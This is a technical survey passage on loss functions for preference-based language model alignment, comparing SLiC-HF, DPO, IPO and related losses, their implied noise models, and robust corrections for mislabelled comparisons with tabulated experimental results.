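In 2023, Zhao and colleagues tested SLiC-HF on summarizing Reddit posts, using T5 models that are small by current standards. They first fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter model on about 117,000 posts with human-written summaries. They also had 64,000 human comparisons of summaries written by other models.

The simpler version, SLiC-HF-direct, trained on the human comparisons directly. For SLiC-HF-sample-rank, the fine-tuned model generated eight summaries per post, and an 11-billion-parameter model trained on the human comparisons ranked them. The table gives the average length of the resulting summaries and how often the ranking model ranked them above the human-written ones. All SLiC-HF rows use the human-written summaries as y_ref.

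| Training | Words | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 23.6 | 45.0% |
| More fine-tuning, on summaries that annotators preferred | 31.2 | 51.7% |
| More fine-tuning, on the best of eight samples | 28.3 | 65.4% |
| SLiC-HF-direct | 41.0 | 82.9% |
| SLiC-HF-sample-rank, pairs from the reward model | 38.4 | 82.4% |
| SLiC-HF-sample-rank, pairs from the ranking model | 38.0 | 86.2% |

The ranking model labelled the training pairs for the last row and also judged the results, which favours that version. SLiC-HF-direct was less stable than its score suggests. Its loss fell as expected, but its summaries kept getting longer during training, despite the supervised term. Zhao and colleagues suspect that training on text from other models caused this. The score comes from a checkpoint they selected with the ranking model.

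Human judges also favoured SLiC-HF. Three raters compared the summaries for each of 100 posts, and by majority vote they chose the sample-rank summary 73% of the time, the human-written one 13%, and each of two fine-tuned baselines 5%. In that comparison, y_ref was the best-ranked sample. Increasing the policy's size to 11 billion parameters raised the win rate measured by the ranking model from 86% to 96%, whereas sampling 64 summaries per post instead of eight made almost no difference.

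Zhao and colleagues also compared their 770-million-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one that Stiennon and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning. Judges preferred SLiC-HF 66% of the time when its pairs came from the ranking model and 56% of the time when they came from the reward model, though the second preference was not statistically significant. The SLiC-HF summaries were longer, at about 37 words against 33 in the comparison using ranking-model pairs, and the two methods performed similarly after controlling for length. SLiC-HF needed about a quarter as much memory for model weights as reinforcement learning with the same size of policy, because it did not keep reward, value and reference models loaded during training.

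## Whether a loss has to come from a noise model

SLiC's hinge loss trains useful policies without assuming anything about annotators' errors, so a noise model is clearly not required in practice. Researchers still disagree about whether to read a loss as a likelihood model or as a penalty on misordered pairs. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) classifies methods partly by the likelihood model underlying each objective, and gives IPO's as "squared margin". Tang and colleagues instead treat a loss as a penalty. If every loss has a likelihood model, DPO and IPO rest on conflicting assumptions about how annotators choose that can be tested.

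### A test for likelihoods

Suppose the margin in favour of y₁ over y₂ is z. A label for y₁ then has a loss of f(z), and a label for y₂ has a loss of f(−z). If f is a negative log-likelihood, exp(−f(z)) and exp(−f(−z)) are the probabilities of the two labels. An annotator who must choose gives one label or the other, so

exp(−f(z)) + exp(−f(−z)) = 1 for every z.

The logistic loss passes this test because exp(−f(z)) is σ(z), and σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1. The probit loss also passes, with Φ in place of σ.

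The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), does not come from a noise model, because the sum of e^(−loss) over the two labels changes with z. At z = 0 both labels have a loss of 1, so the sum is 2e^(−1), or about 0.74. At z = 1 the losses are 0 and 2, so the sum is about 1.14. The squared loss, (z − 1)², fails for the same reason. Its sum is also about 0.74 at z = 0, but at z = 1 the losses are 0 and 4, and the sum is about 1.02.

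Shifting or rescaling cannot make the sum constant for either loss. Adding a constant to the loss multiplies the sum by the same factor at every margin, and stretching the margin only moves each value of the sum to a different z, so only multiplying the loss by some a > 0 could make the sum constant. For the hinge loss, the sum becomes 2e^(−a) at z = 0 and 1 + e^(−2a) at z = 1, and these differ by (1 − e^(−a))², which is positive for every a > 0. For the squared loss, the sum is 2e^(−a) at z = 0 but approaches zero at large margins, because (z − 1)² and (z + 1)² both grow.

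One can force the probabilities to add up to 1 by dividing each by their sum, but this changes the loss. The squared loss then gives y₁ a probability of

exp(−(z − 1)²) / [exp(−(z − 1)²) + exp(−(z + 1)²)] = σ(4z).

The negative logarithm of σ(4z) is DPO's loss with β four times as large, so the repair turns IPO into DPO.

A sum below 1 is acceptable if annotators may declare a tie, as in TODO, but the implied tie probabilities would be strange. If we add the smallest constant to the hinge loss that keeps the sum from exceeding 1, the implied chance of a tie is 35% for equally good responses, zero at a margin of 1 and 12% at very large margins. Under the squared loss, annotators would almost always declare a tie when one response was far better than the other.

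### A likelihood for a different kind of data

The squared loss would correspond to a Gaussian likelihood if annotators reported a number instead of a choice. Suppose an annotator reports m, an estimate of how much better one response is than the other, and m equals z plus a Gaussian error with variance s². The probability density of m is proportional to exp(−(m − z)²/(2s²)), and its negative logarithm is a squared error plus a constant. This density integrates to 1 over all possible reports, so the two-label test does not apply.

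IPO's loss has this form with m = 1 for every preferred response. Taken literally, this would mean that every annotator reported a difference of exactly 1, whether they found one answer slightly clearer or caught an invented source, but reports with Gaussian noise would vary. Raheja and Pochhi's "squared margin" therefore describes the shape of IPO's loss, not a model of how often annotators choose each response.

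### Preference learning as classification

Generalized preference optimization (GPO), the framework of Tang and colleagues, starts from binary classification. The input is a pair of responses, and the label is +1 if the annotator prefers y₁ and −1 otherwise. A classifier scores the pair and predicts the label from the sign of the score. Gradient descent can't directly minimise the number of wrong predictions, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Classification methods therefore replace that count with a function f that penalises the score when its sign is wrong.

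GPO sets the score to the reward difference r₁ − r₂, then replaces this difference with βρ. Tang and colleagues list six curves from the classification literature, three of which already had a counterpart in preference learning. The last two columns show the sum from the likelihood test.

| Loss | f(z) | Preference method | Sum at z = 0 | Sum at z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−z)) | DPO | 1 | 1 |
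| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | SLiC | 0.74 | 1.14 |
| Squared | (z − 1)² | IPO | 0.74 | 1.02 |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | none | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − z)² | none | 0.74 | 1.02 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^z)² | none | 1.56 | 1.52 |

Only the logistic loss is a likelihood for two labels. Tang and colleagues describe their family as convex, although it includes the Savage loss, which is not. They require f to slope downwards at zero, so that the first step away from the reference policy favours the preferred response. For a convex loss, this condition also ensures that the best margin for an isolated pair favours the majority's choice.

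The theorem described earlier, which equates the optimum of f(βρ) with that of two-stage training, covers all six losses and holds however annotators choose.

GPO still assumes that a single score can describe each response. Tang and colleagues trace this assumption to the RLHF objective, which maximises a scalar reward and so assumes that responses can be ranked. For majority cycles, which single scores cannot represent, they suggest a model that scores the two responses jointly, or a different training goal, such as a Nash equilibrium.

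### The margin each loss prefers

A loss that fails the likelihood test may still reveal how often annotators prefer a response. Suppose a fraction p of annotators prefer y₁ to y₂. The average loss on this pair is

p f(z) + (1 − p) f(−z),

and its minimum is the margin that training would reach with unlimited labels and nothing else to fit.

For the logistic loss, setting the slope to zero gives pσ(−z) = (1 − p)σ(z), so e^z = p/(1 − p) and z is the log-odds. For the squared loss, the condition is p(z − 1) + (1 − p)(z + 1) = 0, which gives z = 2p − 1. The hinge loss, as shown earlier, is lowest at +1 if y₁ has a majority and at −1 if y₂ does. For the Savage loss, with q = σ(z), the loss is (1 − q)² on a label for y₁ and q² on a label for y₂. The average, p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², is lowest at q = p, so z is again the log-odds.

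| Loss | Preferred margin | p = 0.8 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log-odds | 1.39 | 4.60 |
| Savage | log-odds | 1.39 | 4.60 |
| Exponential | half the log-odds | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Probit | Φ⁻¹(p) | 0.84 | 2.33 |
| Squared, truncated quadratic | 2p − 1 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Hinge | sign of 2p − 1 | 1 | 1 |

*On the Design of Loss Functions for Classification* (Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos, 2008) tabulates most of these margins for classifiers. It scales the Savage loss differently, as 1/(1 + e^(2z))², so the margin that minimizes its expected value is half the log-odds.

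Under mild assumptions, none of these losses can improve the policy where the reference is poor without making it worse where the reference is ideal, a limitation that Hu and colleagues prove for a wide family of losses containing DPO and IPO. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer y₁, and the reference policy already produces y₁ 80% of the time. With β = 1, the margin that minimises each loss raises this share to 94% under the logistic loss, 88% under the squared loss and 92% under the hinge loss. Every label moves the policy relative to the reference, even where the reference already matches annotators' preferences. This is a fault only if the goal is to match annotators' proportions, since the RLHF objective is meant to favour better responses more strongly than the reference does.

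### Implied links

When a preferred margin identifies p, one can invert the formula to obtain a link function. Inverting the log-odds gives the logistic link. For the squared loss, z = 2p − 1 becomes

p = (1 + z)/2 for z between −1 and 1.

This is the cumulative distribution function of a uniform variable on the interval from −1 to 1. An isolated pair trained with the squared loss therefore reaches the same margin as it would under a model whose noise difference has that distribution.

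The uniform distribution fits poorly with the usual account of noise, in which each response has its own independent error from the same distribution. The difference between two such errors has a characteristic function (the Fourier transform of its distribution) that is never negative, but the uniform distribution's characteristic function, sin(t)/t, is negative between π and 2π. A uniform noise difference would have to come from errors that are dependent or have different distributions, or from a single error in judging the pair as a whole.

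The linear link also makes extreme predictions about chains of comparisons. If 75% of annotators prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the two margins are 0.5 each and add up to 1, so the linear link predicts that everyone prefers A to C. The logistic link predicts 90%. If both figures are 80%, the linear link gives 110%, which has to be cut off at 100%. IPO doesn't need this link to hold across pairs, because the fitted rewards in its derivation represent average win rates against the responses in the dataset.

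The hinge loss has no implied link, because its preferred margin is the same for every size of majority.

### One link, several losses

At every p, the same margin minimizes the average logistic loss and the average Savage loss, even though only the logistic loss comes from a likelihood. Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos built the Savage loss from the squared loss by keeping its minimum average loss at each p, which is proportional to p(1 − p), and replacing its linear link with the logistic one. They point out that choosing a loss fixes both its link and this minimum, but many losses with different links can have the same minimum at every p.

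Choosing only the link also allows many losses, as the following construction shows. Take a link F with F(−z) = 1 − F(z), and any positive function h with h(−z) = h(z). Define f by its slope,

f′(z) = −h(z) F(−z).

The slope of the average loss is then h(z)[F(z) − p], which is zero exactly when F(z) = p. With the logistic link, h(z) = 1 gives the DPO loss and h(z) = 2σ(z)σ(−z) gives the Savage loss. With the linear link, h(z) = 4 gives the squared loss for margins between −1 and 1. With the Gaussian link, h(z) = 1 gives a loss whose gradient weight, Φ(−z), never exceeds 1. The gradient weight of the probit loss, by contrast, keeps growing as a pair becomes more badly misordered. A developer who believes the noise is Gaussian can therefore use a loss other than the probit loss. *An Analysis of Loss Functions for Binary Classification and Regression* (2023) characterises the losses that fit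 a given probability model, including models whose link has no inverse.

Maximum likelihood is one choice of h for each link, and its advantage is efficiency if the noise model is right. Suppose a reward model has one parameter, a feature's weight, and the true weight is 1. Half of the pairs differ by one unit of the feature and half by three, and the annotators' noise is logistic. With many labels, the Savage loss needs about 56% more comparisons than the logistic loss to estimate the weight equally well, because it makes less use of the pairs that differ by three units. If the noise is not logistic, the logistic loss is no longer guaranteed to be more efficient.

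### Proper losses

The theory of proper losses explains which penalties recover probabilities. A loss on a predicted probability is proper if its expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability, and strictly proper if every other prediction has a higher expected loss. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer y₁. With a squared penalty on the predicted probability, which is strictly proper, predicting 80% gives an expected loss of 0.16 and predicting 100% gives 0.20. With an absolute penalty, which is not proper, the same predictions give 0.32 and 0.20, so a model can lower its expected loss by exaggerating the preference.

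A proper loss has two halves, ℓ₁(q) for a label in favour of y₁ and ℓ₀(q) for a label against it, where q is the stated probability that y₁ wins. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, present the classical condition that links them when both are differentiable:

−ℓ₁′(q)/(1 − q) = ℓ₀′(q)/q = w(q),

where w is a non-negative weight function. Each half therefore determines the other up to a constant. For example, if ℓ₀(q) = q², then w(q) = 2, and ℓ₁(q) must be (1 − q)² plus a constant.

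The weight w(q) shows where errors in a probability matter most. It is constant for the squared penalty but equals 1/(q(1 − q)) for the logarithmic one, so the logarithmic weight is about 25 times as large at 99% as at 50%. Both penalties favour the true probability when the model can represent it, but they lead to different compromises when one set of rewards cannot fit every pair.

Combining a proper loss with a link gives a loss on margins, which Reid and Williamson call a composite loss. DPO's loss combines the logarithmic penalty with the logistic link, and the Savage loss combines the squared penalty with the same link.

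### Pairing a loss with any choice model

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DPO Unchained*, use proper losses to argue that developers can stop worrying about the choice model. They say that follow-ups to DPO treat the Bradley-Terry model as a "straitjacket", either keeping it or abandoning any connection to human choice. Their framework covers choice probabilities of the form F(u − u′), where u and u′ are the two responses' scores and F is strictly increasing. F(z) + F(−z) may be less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the annotator abstains, as people choosing a conference speaker might when two candidates are too different to compare.

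Their main theorem is that any strictly decreasing f can be paired with any such F, because some strictly proper loss connects the two. The proof constructs this loss by inverting the link to convert f into a penalty on stated probabilities, then using the condition above to find the other half of the loss.

The exponential loss with the logistic link is an example. The link gives z = log(q/(1 − q)), so the loss e^(−z) on a label for y₁ becomes ℓ₁(q) = (1 − q)/q. The condition then requires ℓ₀(q) to be log(q/(1 − q)), which is z, plus a constant. The average loss is then p e^(−z) + (1 − p)z plus a constant, which is smallest when z equals the log-odds of p. For p = 0.8, the margin is 1.39, which the logistic link converts back to 80%.

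Preference training applies the same function f to every label's own margin, as in DPO and Zhou and colleagues' final objective, and does not use the second half of the proper loss. A label for y₂ therefore has a loss of e^z, where the proper loss would assign z. If 80% of annotators prefer y₁, the expected loss is then lowest at a margin of 0.69, which the logistic link converts to 67%. The theorem guarantees that a matching proper loss exists, but not that training on f recovers the annotators' probabilities under the chosen F.

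One could use both halves by scoring each pair in both orders and averaging. This restores the log-odds, but the loss on a preferred response becomes (e^(−z) − z)/2, which is no longer the exponential loss. Training on f alone recovers the probabilities when the proper loss is symmetric, meaning that ℓ₁(q) = ℓ₀(1 − q), and the link satisfies F(−z) = 1 − F(z). The link is then the one f already implies, which is σ(2z) for the exponential loss.

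The theorem is more informative about the shape of f, which need not be convex but must be strictly decreasing. This excludes IPO's loss, which rises beyond its target. Zhou and colleagues warn that a rising loss can cause problems in optimisation. The hinge loss also fails the condition because it is flat beyond a margin of 1.

Zhou and colleagues tested a non-convex loss in what they call a toy experiment, modifying the exponential loss so that it levels off at a ceiling on badly misordered pairs. They trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models with three different ceilings and had a Gemini model compare their outputs with those of a model trained on the ordinary exponential loss. Averaged over two runs, the modified loss won 53.0% of comparisons with a ceiling of 3, 54.5% with a ceiling of 6 and 44.6% with a ceiling of 10. The highest ceiling changes the loss least but gave the result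 furthest from 50%, so variation between runs may explain much of the pattern.

### What remains a claim about annotators

Their framework still makes assumptions about people, including monotonicity. If annotators prefer A to B at least as strongly as D to E, and B to C at least as strongly as E to F, then they must prefer A to C at least as strongly as D to F.

The divisive poem discussed earlier violates this condition. A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 96% of the time, but A beats C only 69% of the time. If D and E are both B, and F is C, monotonicity requires A to beat C at least 96% of the time, because A beats B more often than B beats an identical copy of itself, which is 50% of the time. Majority cycles also violate the condition. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions about choice could matter for fairness and bias in sensitive applications.

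Within these limits, a developer can train a policy to favour better responses without believing in any particular noise distribution. But anyone who interprets the resulting margin as a percentage has to accept one. A margin of 0.6 corresponds to 80% agreement under the link implied by the squared loss, 73% under the standard Gaussian link and 65% under the logistic link. The developer can check which of these is closest by collecting repeated judgements of the same pairs.

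## Mislabelled comparisons and the tails of the loss

Repeated judgements of a pair show how often annotators disagree, but not why. Some disagreement arises because the answers are close in quality, and it becomes rarer as the reward gap grows. Other disagreement comes from errors that can affect any pair, however large the gap. *RE-PO*, a paper on robust alignment, lists annotator mistakes, inconsistent instructions, uneven expertise and careless or hostile labelling as causes.

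### A model of flipped labels

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, describe such errors with a second random step. The annotator forms a preference according to the link function F, and an error then reverses the recorded label with probability ε, which is below one half. If z is the reward gap in favour of y₁, a label for y₁ can be a correct record of a preference for y₁ or a flipped record of a preference for y₂. Its probability is therefore

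(1 − ε)F(z) + ε(1 − F(z)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)F(z).

This probability always stays between ε and 1 − ε. With logistic noise and ε = 0.1, a gap of 4 gives the better response 88.6% of the labels instead of 98.2%, and no gap, however large, raises its share above 90%. Flips have the same effect as a noise difference that is infinite, in a random direction, with probability 2ε, so they are the heaviest tail that additive noise can have.

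*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) uses an equivalent formula for judgements by language models, which sometimes decline to choose or say they are picking at random. With probability α the choice is a coin toss, and otherwise it follows the Bradley-Terry model. A coin toss agrees with the Bradley-Terry choice half the time, so this is the flip model with ε = α/2.

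Only very lopsided pairs can reveal the flip rate, as with the shape of the noise, because that is where agreement stops rising as the gap grows. If 88.6% of labels favour one response, the gap could be 4 with 10% of labels flipped, or 2.05 with none flipped.

### How common wrong labels are

*ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put preference noise at 20% to 40%, but it counts ambiguous preferences as noise as well as incorrect ones. Agreement between annotators gives an upper limit on flips alone. If two annotators make independent errors at the same rate ε, they disagree on at least a share 2ε(1 − ε) of pairs, even when the pairs are clear. In the human study by Rafailov and colleagues, people disagreed on 35% of pairs in one comparison and 13% in another, so the flip rates were at most 23% and 7%. They were lower if any of the disagreement came from real differences in preference.

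Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, use a trained model rather than new human labels to estimate that about 25% of the labels in Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset (HH) are wrong. When they flipped 40% of the labels in a test dataset, the estimator returned 24% at its default setting and between 25% and 44% at others. They also inspected the HH pairs it flagged. Many contained harmful requests that a model should refuse, and often both responses gave the information anyway. Such a pair may have no right label, so the evidence doesn't show that its label is a mistake.

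### The pull of a badly misordered pair

The effect of a wrong label depends on the tail of the loss. The table gives the gradient weight, −f′(z), for a pair whose labelled winner has a margin of −4, 0 or +4. A positive weight raises the margin and a negative one lowers it. The table uses the formulas that Tang and colleagues list, plus the probit loss.

| Loss | z = −4 | z = 0 | z = +4 |
|---|---|---|---|
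| Logistic (DPO) | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Probit | 4.2 | 0.80 | 0.0001 |
| Squared (IPO) | 10 | 2 | −6 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Truncated quadratic | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Exponential | 54.6 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Savage | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.0006 |

Multiplying a loss by a constant scales its whole row, so comparing weights within a row is more informative than comparing them down a column. As the margin drops from 0 to −4, the logistic weight doubles, the squared weight grows 5-fold, the exponential weight grows 55-fold, and the Savage weight falls to a seventh of its value.

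For example, suppose we fit a reward equal to a weight w times some feature of the response. In 100 ordinary pairs, the responses differ by one unit of the feature, and annotators prefer the response with more of it 75 times. We then add one mislabelled pair, in which the responses differ by ten units and the label favours the one with less.

| Loss | Fitted w, 100 pairs | Fitted w with the mislabelled pair |
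|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| Probit | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Squared | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Hinge | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Savage | 1.10 | 1.10 |

One wrong label in 101 reduces the probit estimate by two thirds and the logistic estimate by nearly half. The hinge estimate does not change, because the majority among the ordinary pairs still outweighs the mislabelled pair. With more such pairs, it changes abruptly: five balance the majority exactly, and a sixth makes w negative.

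The Savage loss looks best here because we assumed in the example that the odd label is wrong. In real data, a margin of −4 shows only that the model and the label disagree. Suppose longer answers win throughout a dataset, except in a few pairs about medical emergencies, where annotators rightly prefer a one-line answer telling the user to call an ambulance. A model that has learned to favour length will give those pairs large negative margins, and a loss that discounts outliers will discount the labels that could correct the model. Even if we double the Savage loss's learning rate to match the logistic loss's weight at a margin of zero, it still needs about 3.5 times as many small steps to bring an isolated pair from −4 to 0, and about 84 times as many from −8.

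In DPO-style training, every margin βρ starts at zero, so correct and flipped labels begin with equal weights. A flipped pair acquires a negative margin only if the policy learns from other pairs that the label is implausible. If the rest of the data contains no evidence about the pair, every loss in the table trains the policy towards the wrong answer.

### Three corrections for a known flip rate

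If the flip rate is known, the most direct remedy is maximum likelihood under the flip model. With logistic noise, the loss on a recorded label is

L_mix = −log[(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)].

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, write its gradient weight as DPO's weight, σ(−z), times

(1 − 2ε)σ(z) / [(1 − 2ε)σ(z) + ε].

This factor is the probability, given the label, that the label reflects a preference rather than a coin toss. It is close to (1 − 2ε)/(1 − ε) when the model assigns the label a probability near 1, and it falls towards zero as that probability approaches zero.

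Conservative DPO, or cDPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues credit to Eric Mitchell (2023), uses label smoothing. It treats each label as if a fraction ε of it belonged to the other response:

L_cDPO = −(1 − ε) log σ(z) − ε log σ(−z).

This loss differs from the mixture likelihood only in averaging outside the logarithm, so by Jensen's inequality it is at least as large as L_mix. The gradient weight is σ(−z) − ε, which reaches zero at z = log((1 − ε)/ε). For ε = 0.1 that is log 9, or about 2.2. A pair that always receives the same label therefore has a finite target margin, as it does under IPO, and further training reduces any margin above that target.

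Robust DPO, or rDPO, is the method of Chowdhury and colleagues. They look for a loss whose average over random flips equals the DPO loss on the clean label. Write ℓ(z) = −log σ(z) for the DPO loss and g for the unknown corrected loss. Since the clean label can favour either response, g has to satisfy two equations:

(1 − ε)g(z) + εg(−z) = ℓ(z),

(1 − ε)g(−z) + εg(z) = ℓ(−z).

Multiply the first by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtract. The terms in g(−z) cancel, and because (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε,

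L_rDPO = [(1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

Conservative DPO adds a share of the loss on the opposite label, whereas robust DPO subtracts it. The identity ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z makes the contrast plainer:

L_cDPO = ℓ(z) + εz, L_rDPO = ℓ(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε).

One modification of the DPO loss penalises large margins, and the other rewards them. The table compares the losses at ε = 0.1. The last two columns give the best margin for an isolated pair when 80% or 100% of its labels favour the same response.

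| Loss | Weight at −4 | Weight at 0 | Weight at +4 | Best margin, 80% | Best margin, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.018 | 1.39 | infinite |
| Mixture likelihood | 0.124 | 0.400 | 0.016 | 1.95 | infinite |
| cDPO | 0.882 | 0.400 | −0.082 | 1.05 | 2.20 |
| rDPO | 1.107 | 0.625 | 0.143 | 1.95 | infinite |

If label flips reduce a true preference of 87.5% to a label share of 80%, the mixture likelihood and robust DPO both recover the true preference, with a fitted margin of 1.95 (σ(1.95) = 87.5%). Conservative DPO instead lowers the 80% to 74%, because it smooths labels that already include the flips. It is useful for preventing near-certain fits to single labels, but it doesn't correct label errors.

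The mixture likelihood and robust DPO agree on the best margin for an isolated pair but treat a suspicious label in opposite ways. At a margin of −4, robust DPO gives the label nine times the weight that the mixture likelihood does. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that robust DPO updates more aggressively than DPO in the wrong direction when a label is flipped. They rely on correct labels outnumbering flipped ones, so that the errors cancel on average. They also object that the mixture likelihood is biased, because its average over flips does not equal the DPO loss. The loss value is biased in this sense, but Xu and colleagues prove that the minimum is in the right place if the flip rate is estimated correctly.

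Robust DPO needs extra data to average out labelling errors. For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, Chowdhury and colleagues show that it needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO with clean labels, where ε is the flip rate. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as many at 40%.

Robust DPO also needs an accurate value of ε, the flip rate, which developers rarely have. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it by cross-validation. Suppose the true rate is 10% but the developer assumes 20%, and 80% of a pair's labels favour one response. Robust DPO then attributes all the disagreement to flips, and the best margin becomes infinite. When every label agrees, its loss has no lower bound, whereas the mixture loss levels off at −log(1 − ε).

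The same correction applies to other losses, and Chowdhury and colleagues also give a version for whole rankings. For the squared loss (z − 1)², the correction only moves the target from 1 to 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.25 at ε = 0.1. Dividing β by 1.25 has the same effect on IPO's solution, so a developer who tunes β on clean validation data may make this correction unintentionally.

### Losses that do not need the flip rate

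Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, avoid estimating ε by using symmetric losses, for which f(z) + f(−z) is a constant K. An example is the sigmoid loss, f(z) = 1/(1 + e^z). Averaged over flips, such a loss becomes

(1 − ε)f(z) + εf(−z) = (1 − 2ε)f(z) + εK.

Uniform flips therefore shrink and shift the loss but don't change where its minimum is. However, the margin no longer estimates a probability. At the same distance from zero, a flipped label and a correct one pull the margin equally hard in opposite directions, so any majority of labels pushes an isolated pair's margin towards infinity. Only the order of the responses is meaningful. Nishimori and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the right order is enough for the trained policy to earn more reward than the reference policy.

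They also claim that one-sided errors reduce to uniform ones, because swapping the two responses in a pair swaps the label. This holds for a bias towards whichever response appears first, if the order is random, but not for one of their own examples, annotators who favour a particular model's answers. If 40% of people truly prefer that model's answer, and errors flip 40% of the remaining labels in its favour, it receives 64% of the labels, whatever order the pair is stored in.

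Fujisawa and colleagues reach a similar loss from robust statistics. They require a flipped label's influence to vanish as the model becomes surer that the label is wrong. DPO, cDPO, rDPO and IPO do not meet this criterion. The label's weight approaches 1 in DPO, 1 − ε in cDPO and 1 + ε/(1 − 2ε) in rDPO, and it grows without limit in IPO. The mixture likelihood, which they do not include in their comparison, meets the criterion. Their own method, Hölder-DPO, has a parameter γ that defaults to 2, which gives the training loss 2σ(z)³ − 3σ(z)². This is another symmetric loss, because its values at z and −z add up to −1.

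### Experiments with flipped labels

Researchers test these methods by flipping a known share of labels before training. Chowdhury and colleagues had GPT-2 Large complete film reviews and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment and flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO trained on the flipped labels had a mean reward of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. The other methods trained on flipped labels scored lower, with SLiC at 0.90, DPO at 0.88, cDPO at 0.83 and IPO at 0.82.

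Later work has not reproduced this advantage. Fujisawa and colleagues used the same model, task and flip rate, and report that Hölder-DPO, with a reward of 0.942, beat every baseline, including robust DPO. Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama 3.2-3B on HH and on UltraFeedback and gave robust DPO the true flip rate, yet it did no better than DPO. The table lists the win rates (%), as judged by GPT-4-family models, for models of 3 billion parameters or more with 40% of labels flipped. The opponents differ between papers, so scores can only be compared within a row.

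| Model and data | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | The paper's own method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B, HH | 79.6 | 79.7 | 79.7 | 82.1 (sigmoid loss) | Nishimori and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2-3B, UltraFeedback | 55.5 | 54.4 | 55.2 | 60.7 (sigmoid loss) | Nishimori and colleagues |
| Ministral-8B, OASST1 | 58.0 | – | 57.4 | 63.1 (Hölder-DPO) | Fujisawa and colleagues |
| NeMo-12B, OASST1 | 60.2 | – | 59.9 | 64.7 (Hölder-DPO) | Fujisawa and colleagues |
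| Llama 3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 56.1 | 56.1 | 55.9 | 68.5 (FA-DPO) | Xu and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 35.4 | 34.6 | 36.7 | 59.0 (FA-DPO) | Xu and colleagues |

Robust DPO's weak results may come from how it weights pairs. At ε = 0.4 it adds 2 to DPO's weight, so every pair has a weight between 2 and 3, and correct and flipped labels count almost equally throughout training. On the film reviews, the errors could cancel because nearly all pairs reflect the same preference about sentiment. General dialogue is less repetitive, so errors may cancel less there.

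Resistance to the added flips explains only part of the sigmoid loss's lead over DPO. On UltraFeedback, the sigmoid loss led by 3.0 points before Nishimori and colleagues flipped any labels, and by 5.2 points with 40% flipped. The initial lead may come from errors in the original labels, or from the use of β = 0.1 for every loss, which may not suit them all equally. The researchers found a larger effect in their test on pairs of handwritten digits. With 40% of labels flipped, a reward model trained with the logistic loss ranked 58.3% of test pairs correctly, against 68.8% with the sigmoid loss. The reward model trained for 100 epochs, which gave it time to memorise wrong labels, while the language models trained for one.

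Xu and colleagues argue that uniform flips are unrealistic because some content is harder to judge. Their method, FA-DPO, uses the mixture likelihood with a separate ε for each pair, which a small logistic regression predicts from features such as response length. To test it, they reversed every label whose flip score, computed from the same kinds of features, passed a threshold. Those pairs had a flip probability of one, which breaks the assumption that ε is below one half.

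Systematic errors of this kind can do far more damage than random ones. When Pythia-1B was trained with DPO on a cleaned version of HH, flipping 10% of the labels cut its win rate from 87% to 34%. In Nishimori and colleagues' test, DPO lost only 5 points on HH with 40% random flips. The models and data also differ, but the contrast suggests that the flip rate alone is a poor predictor of the harm.

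FA-DPO kept a win rate of 89% in the Pythia test, but the test suited it. With artificially added flips, its flip model used only length features, yet its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the true flip probabilities. Real labelling errors may be less predictable. On UltraFeedback's original labels, FA-DPO's win rate was 66.9%, against 67.0% for DPO.

Allowing flip rates above one half also makes the labels ambiguous. A 90% preference with a 10% flip rate gives a label a probability of 82%, and so does a 10% preference with a 90% flip rate. Xu and colleagues therefore start from what the language model has learned early in training, before it fits the errors. With 20% of labels flipped, skipping this warm-up reduced accuracy on clean test pairs from 97–99% to 77–85%.

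A developer can also use a robust loss to find pairs with doubtful labels, remove those pairs, and train with an ordinary loss. Fujisawa and colleagues removed the pairs that Hölder-DPO flagged in HH, and every method they tested improved. Plain DPO on the filtered data beat Hölder-DPO on the full data. But filtering discards labels that a robust loss would only give less weight, and a flagged label may record an unusual but sincere preference. Asking several people to judge the flagged pairs again would separate many of the labelling mistakes from the real disagreements.

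## When the noise distribution is unknown or wrongly assumed

Corrections for flipped labels assume that, apart from the flips, annotators' choices follow a known link function, usually the logistic one. This assumption can fail in three ways. Annotators may all share one reward but have noise of a different shape than the link function implies. They may have different rewards, which the dataset then pools. Or their preferences may form patterns, such as majority cycles, that no single reward can produce.

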